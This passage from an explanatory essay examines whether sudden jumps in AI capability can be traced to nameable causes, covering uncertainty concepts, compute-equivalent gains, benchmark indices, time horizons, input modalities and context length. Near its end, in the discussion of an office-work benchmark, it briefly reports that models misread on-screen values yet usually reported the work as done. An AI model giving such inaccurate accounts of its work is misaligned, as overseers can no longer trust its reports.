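# Can surprise jumps in AI capability be broken down into nameable causes?

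## What it means to say that AI might suddenly become much more capable

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved fast in the 2020s, and much of the debate about its future is over how well anyone can predict the next improvements. Some people think AI could suddenly become much more capable in ways that nobody can specify beforehand. People usually call these possibilities "unknown unknowns". Both those who fear the technology and those who expect great things of it appeal to them. Both groups' claims are hard to refute because neither group has to describe what it predicts.

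A natural reply to the claim that AI may suddenly improve is to ask what would be different about the system after the jump. It might accept video and sound where its predecessor accepted only text. It might work with more material at once, such as a whole archive instead of a single report (engineers call this capacity the *context window*). Or someone might give it tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Each of these answers names a *dimension*, meaning a property of an AI system that engineers can change and measure. Together, the answers form a *decomposition*, which replaces the general claim with a list of named dimensions along which AI could improve. If the list holds up, the vague prospect of a jump becomes a handful of engineering questions, some of which already have answers.

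*AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, compares people who test AI models to Easter egg hunters who do not know how many eggs there are. A test can show that a model has an ability, but it is much harder to show that it lacks one. A single lie in a hundred tests is enough to show that a model can lie, but if it never lies, the testers have learned only about those hundred situations. CFG adds that some abilities, such as answering questions in Farsi, have appeared or improved sharply when developers built larger models.

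One speaker, though, is talking about abilities, meaning what a system can do, while the other is talking about causes, meaning what engineers would have to change. A developer may know a year ahead that the next system will have a larger context window and still not know what users will manage to do with it. Conversely, people expected for decades that computers would translate speech and write programs, without knowing which technique would make that possible. So a list of causes can address a worry about abilities only if there is a reliable link between the two.

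### Risk, uncertainty and things nobody has thought of

American defence engineers were using the phrase "unknown unknowns" by the late 1960s, but Donald Rumsfeld made it famous in 2002, when he was US Secretary of Defense. At a briefing that February, a reporter mentioned reports that there was no evidence of a direct link between Baghdad and certain terrorist organisations. In the transcript, CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld replies that there are known knowns, known unknowns and also "unknown unknowns; the ones we don't know we don't know". Another reporter then objected that nobody had asked about anything unknowable, only whether Rumsfeld knew of any evidence. In the exchange about AI, one party likewise invokes what nobody can know and the other asks for particulars.

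A *known unknown* is a question that someone can state but not answer. An *unknown unknown* is a possibility that nobody has thought of.

Economists draw a different line, between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are spread across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. Knight used "uncertainty", now called *Knightian uncertainty*, for situations so nearly unique that no such group exists. A business owner may be able to list every outcome and still have no sound basis for a probability. Knight also observed that people facing a single decision express their hunches as fractions anyway, and act on them as they would on real odds. He mentioned events that nobody imagined only briefly, as a possible extra factor, describing them as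 "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

*Radical Uncertainty* (Kay and King, 2020) replaces Knight's distinction with one between "resolvable" and *radical* uncertainty. Uncertainty is resolvable if a person can remove it by looking something up, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, or can describe it with a known probability distribution, as with a roulette wheel. All other uncertainty is radical. It includes ignorance, vagueness, ambiguity and badly posed problems, and often people do not know even what kinds of things might happen. This last feature matters most for AI, where the possible outcomes cannot all be listed and probabilities over them are therefore not well defined.

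Opening a café involves all of these kinds of uncertainty. The owner does not know whether the coffee machine will break down in its first year, but the maker has sold thousands of machines and can state how many failed. That is a known unknown, and in Knight's terms a risk. Whether the neighbourhood will take to the café is also a known unknown. The owner can list the outcomes (it thrives, it scrapes by, it closes), but there is no set of identical cafés on identical streets from which to count how often each occurs, so the uncertainty is Knightian. The owner cannot list all the ways the trade might look in sixty years, so that uncertainty is radical. An unknown unknown is a particular item missing from that list. Nobody can give a current example, because naming it would make it a known unknown, but a café owner in 1960 had surely never considered that strangers would one day rate the coffee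 on their mobile phones. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed formal ways to leave room for such items, usually through a *catch-all*, an "everything else" entry that closes the list.

Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, has described radical uncertainty as similar to Rumsfeld's unknown unknowns but much wider. COVID-19 shows the difference. People knew that pandemics were likely, as King and Kay point out, but they knew too little to put a probability on a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. Much of what people call unknown unknowns in AI also seems to consist of possibilities that people have identified but can't assign a defensible probability to. For instance, researchers have named and studied the idea that AI systems might speed up AI research, but experts disagree widely about how likely a large effect is.

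### The working vocabulary of AI progress

A *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. Nearly all leading models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple arithmetic operations with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Developers feed the network enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This process, called *training*, takes the place of writing out the program's rules by hand. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation that training takes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from more than a hundred experts, estimated that the largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that training compute for the most compute-intensive models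 had been growing about fivefold a year. *Inference compute* is the calculation a model performs later, when it answers.

Researchers compare models with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score can be misleading if the test questions were in the training data. Bengio and colleagues warn that even without such leakage, results under controlled conditions often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

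A *scaling law* is an observed regularity between the resources that go into a model and its performance. When developers multiply training compute by ten, performance tends to improve by a predictable amount, and this has held while models grew about a millionfold in size. Companies base very large investments on this pattern, but it has no mathematical guarantee and could break down at scales nobody has tried. Scaling laws also describe overall technical measures, so a developer can predict the overall improvement well and still be wrong about which skills will come with it.

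People rarely use a model by itself. The *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts, memory and retries, and an *agent* is a model running in a scaffold that takes a series of actions towards a goal. An agent might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The distinction matters when explaining a jump in ability, because a programmer can improve an agent considerably by rewriting the scaffold without changing the model.

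The last term needs more room, because so much of the debate rests on it. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In its usual form the curve is

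p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)),

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, and a and b are numbers fitted to that agent. The longer the task, the lower the chance. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) equals one half, which happens when log t = a/b.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though readoften mistake it for the length of time the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every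 time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Equal steps on this scale also differ in difficulty. The statistician William Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He found that among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The measure also works best where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, which calls for judgement, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

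### Surprises of timing, size and kind

People who say AI surprised them can mean that an ability arrived at an unexpected time, that an improvement was unexpectedly large, or that they had never considered that kind of ability. Each claim needs different evidence, and the first is the easiest to document.

Bengio and colleagues put the best 50% time horizon in 2025 at 2.5 hours and reported that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. A 40-hour working week is sixteen times as long, or four doublings, so at that pace models would have reached week-long tasks some 28 months later, in late 2027 or early 2028. They got there sooner. In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relayed the headline figures: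 a horizon of about a work week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling every 3.6 months. METR had added longer tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the surprise was clearly in the timing, because anyone in 2025 could have described a week-long task.

A different kind of surprise is about how much a model improves at something it can already do. Language models could already add numbers, badly, and researchers might have expected them to get a little better at it with each larger model. Instead, Bengio and colleagues recount, the models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

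CFG gives an odd example of surprise about kind. After the release of ChatGPT, two researchers discovered that when they asked it to repeat the term "SolidGoldMagikarp", it defined the word "distribute". Nobody had a test for this because nobody had thought to look for it. However, this is a quirk and hardly a skill. Clear examples of a valuable ability that no one had imagined are harder to find, since people wanted machines to translate, program and prove theorems long before machines could do so.

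Only a surprise about what kind of ability appears is an unknown unknown in the strict sense. When an ability arrives early, or a step is larger than expected, someone had asked the right question but estimated the answer badly. A record of forecasts that were too low is therefore weak evidence that there are abilities nobody can name. It may still be evidence against a particular breakdown of causes, because a familiar ability can arrive early through a technique that was missing from everyone's list. For a government or company that has to prepare, losing a year of warning may do as much damage as facing something entirely new.

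### What a decomposition needs in order to work

Suppose that engineers describe an AI system by n dimensions, x₁ to xₙ, and that its performance P on some task depends on them through a rule f, so that P = f(x₁, …, xₙ). To decompose a jump in P is to trace it back to changes in the x's. In the simplest case the contributions add up:

ΔP ≈ w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + … + wₙΔxₙ,

where Δ means "change in" and each w expresses how much its dimension counts. Anyone who wants to use such a formula to limit future surprises, and not merely to explain past ones, relies on four conditions.

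The list has to include every property that can change performance P, each as its own x. If a property is missing, P can jump even though no listed x has changed.

Engineers have to be able to measure the dimensions. Otherwise, two laboratories may agree that better "judgement" would transform an agent but have no way to settle whether the new version has better judgement than the old one.

The effects have to combine by a rule known in advance, such as addition. Otherwise, a longer context window and a new tool might each help slightly on their own, but together turn a useless agent into a formidable one without warning.

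Finally, small changes in the dimensions have to produce proportionate changes in performance. Otherwise, raising training compute by a few per cent could take a model from failing nearly every problem of some type to solving nearly all of them. This would be an extreme case of what researchers call an emergent ability.

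## Listing the sources of improvement and putting them on one scale

To add up the effects of a new tool, a better prompt and a larger training run, an analyst has to express them all in the same unit. Benchmark points don't work, because gaining five points on a hard mathematics test may take far more progress than gaining five on an easy quiz. Some researchers convert each cause of improvement into an equivalent amount of training compute. Others apply statistics to test results to place models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability.

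### Five ways to improve a finished model

Early forecasts of AI progress focused on the main training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts the techniques developers apply to a model afterwards into five types.

Tool use means teaching a model to use a calculator or a web browser, for example. Prompting means changing the model's input text, such as by adding a few solved examples. Scaffolding means programs that organise the model's reasoning and pass information between several copies of it. In solution selection, the model produces many candidate answers and another procedure picks which one to submit. Data generation means producing better material for *fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training, usually aimed at a particular skill.

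This is a decomposition in the sense of the previous section, but its categories overlap. An agent usually combines tools, prompts and a scaffold, and many scaffolds also generate several candidate solutions. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and describe their examples as representative, not exhaustive.

### Training compute as a common currency

To compare the techniques, Davidson and colleagues estimated a *compute-equivalent gain* for each: how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement. A researcher measures a model's score without the technique and then with it. The next step is to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that reaches the higher score unaided. The gain is

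CEG = C′ / C,

where C is the training compute of the original model and C′ is the compute that the unaided model would need.

Suppose that multiplying a model's training compute by ten would add 10 points to its score, and that a tool adds 7. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the tool is worth seven-tenths of a tenfold increase. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore 10^0.7, or about fivefold. More generally,

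CEG = 10^(g/k),

where g is the number of points the technique adds and k is the number that ten times the compute would add.

The conversion also makes it possible to add up the gains from different techniques. If a better prompt adds 3 points to the same score, its gain is 10^0.3, or about twofold. If the tool and the prompt together add all 10 points, their combined gain is tenfold, which is the product of five and two, and the exponents, 0.7 and 0.3, add up to 1.

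The survey took its data from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments. The data usually allowed only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use five tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The table gives one example of each type.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer |
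|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer, with a calculator, search engine, translator, calendar and question-answering system | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: worked examples that lead the model to reason step by step | About 9 on some tests of arithmetic and common sense | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores and revises many possible programs | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
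| Solution selection | A second model rates 100 candidate solutions | More than 26 on mathematical word problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data generation | A model writes coding puzzles and trains on the solutions that work | More than 22 on a programming test | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million by the survey's estimate, so many organisations that could never have trained such a model could afford to improve one. A jump in ability might therefore come from someone other than the original developer. These figures are from 2023 and cover models that are now obsolete, and developers have since made several of the techniques a standard part of their products.

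Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the method has serious weaknesses. A large gain may only mean that extra compute does little for the task. In the example above, if ten times the compute added 2 points instead of 10, the same 7-point tool would have a gain of 10^3.5, or more than 3,000, without being any more useful. This happened with Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific papers. On one mathematics test, the formula gave a gain of 1.2 million for the fine-tuning combined with a vote among the model's answers. Davidson and colleagues thought some of their estimates for Minerva were implausibly high.

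Gains also vary widely from task to task, which a single multiplier for "tools" or "better data" would hide. Toolformer hardly improved at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had an estimated gain of more than 3,900 based on how much human raters liked its answers, but no gain on many standard language tests.

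It is also unclear whether the gains multiply. Two techniques may correct the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combinations usually yield much less than the product of the separate gains, but they found too few studies to check. Their figures for AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, show how irregular the contributions can be. A version with about a billion weights initially solved 6.7% of problems. Its developers then added techniques one by one. The first three raised the figure to 6.8%, the next two raised it to 12.4%, and the sixth lowered it to 12.2%. Because the developers added the techniques in only one order, these figures don't show what each would have done alone.

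The method works best when a technique makes a model better at something it could already do. If a technique makes a new kind of task possible, the improvement has no compute-equivalent gain, which is the method's worst gap for explaining surprise jumps. A bare language model cannot browse the web or operate laboratory equipment, however much compute went into its training, so there is no C′ to put in the formula. The survey therefore gives no figure for many of its agents, including one that played Minecraft and another that planned and ran chemical experiments.

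### Aschenbrenner's sum

The best-known attempt to add up all of AI progress is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening essay of his series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He counts progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and divides it among three causes.

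One source of improvement is the amount of computation used in training, which had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Another is algorithmic efficiency, which had grown at about the same rate. A training method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute counts as one order of magnitude of "effective compute". The third is "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has.

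Aschenbrenner estimates that between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, compute grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude and efficiency by 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6, plus unhobbling. He forecasts another 3 to 6 in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5, again plus unhobbling.

Aschenbrenner's sum has no number for unhobbling. He calls it the "hardest to quantify" of the three sources of improvement, concedes that it is hard to put on the same scale as the others, and leaves it out of his main graph. To show that it matters, he cites the survey by Davidson and colleagues for gains of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks, and he suggests that unhobbling is roughly as important as either of the other sources. If so, the sum omits a source about as large as each of the two it includes.

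The word also covers very different things: training on human feedback, step-by-step prompts, scaffolds, tools, longer context windows and further rounds of training. Some of these seem to belong in other categories. The essay describes a longer context as "effectively a large compute efficiency gain", so an analyst could count it under efficiency or unhobbling, or mistakenly under both. The essay offers little evidence when it does convert such gains into training compute. It suggests that letting a model think for 10,000 times as long might be worth about 1,000 times as much training compute, a ratio taken from experiments with the board game Hex.

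People can also use "unhobbling" to explain away any failure. If GPT-4 cannot do something that a bright high-school student can, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but still be hobbled by something. Unless someone says beforehand which handicap is responsible and how much removing it should help, no result could count against the claim that the model is hobbled. Unhobbling techniques clearly work, and engineers can measure several of them one at a time. But as a category, "unhobbling" works much like the catch-all at the end of a list, even though it appears among the named causes.

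Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and infers that a similar increase in effective compute should bring another jump of the same size. This inference also assumes that there is some way to tell when two jumps in ability are equal.

### Joining many benchmarks into one index

No single benchmark can supply that measure. Weak models all score close to zero on a hard test and strong models all score close to 100% on an easy one, so each test distinguishes models only within a limited range. Schools have a similar difficulty when pupils sit different exams, and *item response theory* is the statistical method that educational testers developed to deal with it. It estimates test takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In its simplest form,

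P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)),

where P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the test taker's ability and d is the difficulty of the question. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It is about 73% if ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI, treating each benchmark as one large question. Their equation is

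score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, known as the logistic function. The extra term α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

A small example shows how this links models that never took the same test. Suppose all slopes equal 1. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A middling model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it two units above the old model. It scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark is one unit above the middling model. A new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts it one unit above that benchmark and four units above the old model.

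A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The data cannot determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, so the researchers set zero at the difficulty of an old benchmark, WinoGrande, and fixed its slope at 1.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes a regularly updated scale of AI capability, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. Benchmarks differ in slope, which is how quickly scores rise as capability increases. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on the index, but a model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A modest improvement in capability can therefore look like a leap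 on a benchmark with a steep slope, such as ARC-AGI.

### Why a leap has no fixed size

In its guide to the index, Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis denies that the index, or any other measure of AI capability, has equal units in this sense.

Lewis wants an interval scale, on which one unit is the same amount everywhere, as with degrees Celsius. A test score can measure ability on such a scale only if the score reflects what the test measures and what the test measures corresponds to what people care about. If someone gets six out of ten on a maths test and a friend gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better. Both relationships need only be roughly right to rank two people, but they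 have to be almost exact to measure the distance between them.

Chess ratings are among the few scores that measure very nearly what people mean by being good at something. They predict who will win, and a 100-point lead always means about a 64% chance of beating the other player. But a model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests isn't necessarily a thousand times better at building software.

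The equal units in the Epoch index come from the choice of curve. The logistic function counts the step from 50% to 73% and the step from 73% to 88% as one unit each. On a straight line, the first step would be about one and a half times as large as the second. Lewis points out that the scores give little basis for choosing between the two, because a straight line with cut-off ends fits the benchmark data about as well as the logistic curve, and both account for about 87% of the variation. The method also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, only the order of the models is certain. Test designers also keep writing new benchmarks to separate the latest models, and Lewis suspects that this explains part of the index's faster rise since 2024.

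Time horizons do have a natural unit and a true zero, but treating them as a direct measure of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes, a gain of 426. Taken literally, this means that one update was a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is about 1.3 doublings. On the Epoch AI index, it is 5 points, compared with 24 between the original GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 is better on every measure, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on which one is used.

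Lewis makes a similar point about effective compute, which affects both of the sums above. A method that needs a tenth of the compute can meaningfully be called ten times as efficient, but that doesn't make the resulting model ten times as capable, or guarantee that each further factor of ten adds the same amount of ability. Compute-equivalent gains are a better measure of how much money a technique saves than of how much it changes what an AI can do.

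Someone who cares only about the length of the jobs an AI can finish may reject the intuition Lewis relies on, that a single update cannot outweigh the whole history of computing. That person's purpose supplies the unit. Measuring a jump in capability as such is harder because no purpose supplies one. Ho and colleagues ran into this problem when their method made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 possibly twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had been less impressed by the later step. They suggested that the many releases in between had made it feel smaller, or that their data on early models were too sparse. Lewis suspects that the sizes came from the assumptions of the method. Without an independent scale to check against, it is hard to see what evidence could decide the matter.

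### What the numbers can still rank

The order of the models is much more robust. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, provides a partial test. It used the Epoch index to judge how capable the models in those papers were. When it replaced that index with one from the company Artificial Analysis, two of its main results kept their direction, although the substitute covered only 55% of the 18,574 papers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) applied its own version of item response theory to Artificial Analysis's benchmark results. Its ranking correlated with the company's at between 0.91 and 0.99, where 1 would mean an identical order. Both rankings use the same test results, so this is evidence that the order holds under a different formula, but not that the tests measure the right thing.

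The scale also can't reliably rank models whose scores are close. In Epoch AI's figures from mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, but the uncertainty on each score is about three points either way, so it's unclear which is ahead. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are far enough apart that their 90% ranges don't overlap.

Some comparisons of gap size also hold on any scale that keeps the order. If model A is weaker than B and B is weaker than C, the gap from A to C is larger than the gap from B to C, because it includes that gap. But for adjacent gaps, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 and GPT-4 to GPT-5, stretching one part of the scale can reverse which is larger. Lewis allows that people can often rank such gaps roughly by judgement. For example, the United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and hardly anyone would doubt that it is closer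 to Iceland. People's judgements about AI differ much more.

Anyone who predicts or denies a "sudden jump" in AI therefore needs to name what will jump. A rise from 5% to 40% in the share of real software bugs that an agent can fix has a definite size, and people can check whether it happened. Lewis recommends being this specific, and for cybersecurity suggests looking at recorded incidents and insurance premiums as well as test results.

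### Profiles in place of a single number

Even a perfect unit would not help much if there were no single ability to measure. Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot really capture a model's capabilities. In their data, Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very good in its field, and now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

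Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, go further and propose reporting a whole profile. AI is "jagged" in that it performs at expert level on some hard tasks and fails at others that most people find simple. For each task i, the team at Google DeepMind calculates

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i,

where x_i is the model's score, μ_i is the average human score and σ_i is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely human scores vary. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below people. They cap it at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score doesn't swamp the rest. The profile is the full set of these values, and their own standard deviation gives a "jaggedness index", which is zero if the model is equally good or bad at everything relative to people.

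Their worked example uses two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in competition mathematics and −1.02 in visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47. The average rose from 0.49 to 1.38, but it doesn't show that mathematics improved only slightly while visual reasoning went from well below the human average to above it. The jaggedness index fell from 1.50 to 0.91, meaning the model's abilities had become more even.

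Part of that evenness may come from the tests. The mathematics competition has 15 questions, so even a perfect score would have given only 2.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2 of the 15 points. It had far more room to improve on the puzzles. Lewis's objection also applies to a profile, since a standard deviation among humans is a convenient unit that need not represent equal amounts of ability, much like the points on an IQ test. The cap also hides any improvement above it, so a model that went from 3 to 30 standard deviations above people would show no change.

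Still, a profile suits an analysis by named causes better than a single index does. Most of the techniques in the 2023 survey helped with some tasks and had no effect on others, and a profile can show where each one helped. A profile also makes it easier to notice a sharp rise in one dangerous skill, which an average over forty benchmarks could easily hide.

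## What a system can take in: kinds of input and length of context

New kinds of input are among the improvements with no compute-equivalent gain, because no amount of extra compute would let a text-only model describe a photograph. The kinds of input a model accepts and the length of its context window are probably the easiest dimensions to name, since developers usually publish both when they release a model. It is less clear how much anyone can predict from them.

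### How pictures and sound become tokens

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into *tokens*, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. The software then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The network calculates only with vectors, so engineers can feed it anything they can turn into a sequence of vectors. They call each kind of input a *modality*.

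Systems that accept images usually cut each one into small squares called patches, and an additional neural network, the encoder, turns each patch into a vector. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, cut into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 vectors, which take up about as much of the context window as 770 words of text. By training on pictures and text together, the model learns to connect a patch that shows a dog with the word "dog".

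To process sound, software cuts the recording into slices of a fraction of a second and measures the strength of each pitch in each slice. An encoder then turns the measurements into vectors. Video usually becomes a series of still frames, perhaps one per second. If each frame takes 256 tokens, an hour of video takes 3,600 × 256 = 921,600 tokens, which nearly fills a window of a million tokens. A model that accepts video may therefore be of little use for long films until its window grows too, so the effects of input type and context length don't simply add up.

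The conversion also loses detail. A model that receives one frame per second can miss a card trick, and if the software shrinks a page before cutting it up, the model may confuse a 3 with an 8.

The abilities that a new kind of input makes possible are fairly easy to list. A model that accepts images can compare the bars in a chart, whereas a text-only model needs someone to type out the figures. An image model can also find a button in a screenshot and output the coordinates for a click, which the scaffold then carries out.

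### Two years of a computer-use benchmark

OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether agents can operate a computer in this way. Its 369 tasks run on a full desktop system inside a virtual machine. As *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes it, the agent receives a written instruction and screenshots, sometimes with a text description of the buttons and labels on the screen. It can move the mouse, click, scroll and type. At the end, a script inspects the machine to check whether the agent has done the task.

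In the original tests, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model 12.24%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). By July 2026, leading agents were above 85% on a revised version of the test. In August, an agent from a company in Zhejiang, China, reached 90.2%, according to a Hangzhou news site (赵, 2026, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*). Some models could already read screenshots in 2024, so a new kind of input can't explain the rise.

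A score above the human average on OSWorld also doesn't mean that an agent can do any office job. The original tasks take an agent fewer than 30 steps on average, while those in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take more than 250 and mostly require moving information between programs. A typical OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person about 1.6 hours. *Desktop-Delta Bench* reports a best early result of 20.6% of tasks fully completed, or 54.8% with credit for partial work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives later scores of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The later scores show progress between the two models, but they may include partial credit, so they may not be comparable with the 20.6%.

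Some models also do far worse when the software changes. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested agents on a different set of desktop programs. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small open model with a reported OSWorld score of 52.3%, completed only 5.7% of the new tasks. GPT-5.4, the best model in that test, completed 68.3%. Both models could take in the same screens, so that ability was little help in predicting which of them could cope with unfamiliar programs.

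Researchers can measure how much a modality contributes by testing the same model with and without it. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) comes close to this with 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. With code tools instead of the browser, they scored about 2 points higher at a third to half of the cost. So for these tasks, a model that can edit the files through code doesn't need to see the screen.

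When the models gained the code tools, they also lost the mouse and keyboard, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of vision. Vision would presumably matter more for a program that code cannot access. Still, the models lost few points in the browser, mostly by misreading values on the screen, and they usually reported the work as done anyway.

### The advertised window and the usable one

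Context windows have grown beyond the length of most books. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan et al., 2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol's context window at 1.05 million tokens, or about 790,000 words, compared with about 566,000 in *War and Peace*. The listed size is the maximum the system will accept, but models often get worse well before they reach it, a decline engineers call *context rot*.

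How much of its context window a model can use depends on the task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested GPT-5, which accepts 272,000 tokens. The model had little trouble finding a single phrase in a very long text, since there is only one thing to find however long the text is. It scored 44% at 131,000 tokens on OOLONG, a test that requires classifying nearly every line and combining the results. A harder variant requires comparing nearly every pair of entries, and a list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs. On that variant GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 with an input of only 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window.

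In all of these tests except the search for a phrase, a longer input also means more work. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to keep the problem the same and pad the input. Du, Tian and colleagues did this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), using problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the information and the question. They separately checked that the model could still find the information by asking it to recite the problem word for word.

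With essays as padding to bring the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than without the padding. Replacing the essays with blank spaces lowered accuracy less, but still substantially. When Du and colleagues masked the padding so that the models could not attend to it, leaving only the distance between information and question, two small models still lost at least 7.9 points on every test. Larger commercial models were steadier. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.

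Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that when a model has to look up a fact, the main problem is what the rest of the text contains. A model spreads a fixed total of attention over the tokens in its window. The share that goes to the relevant evidence is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j)),

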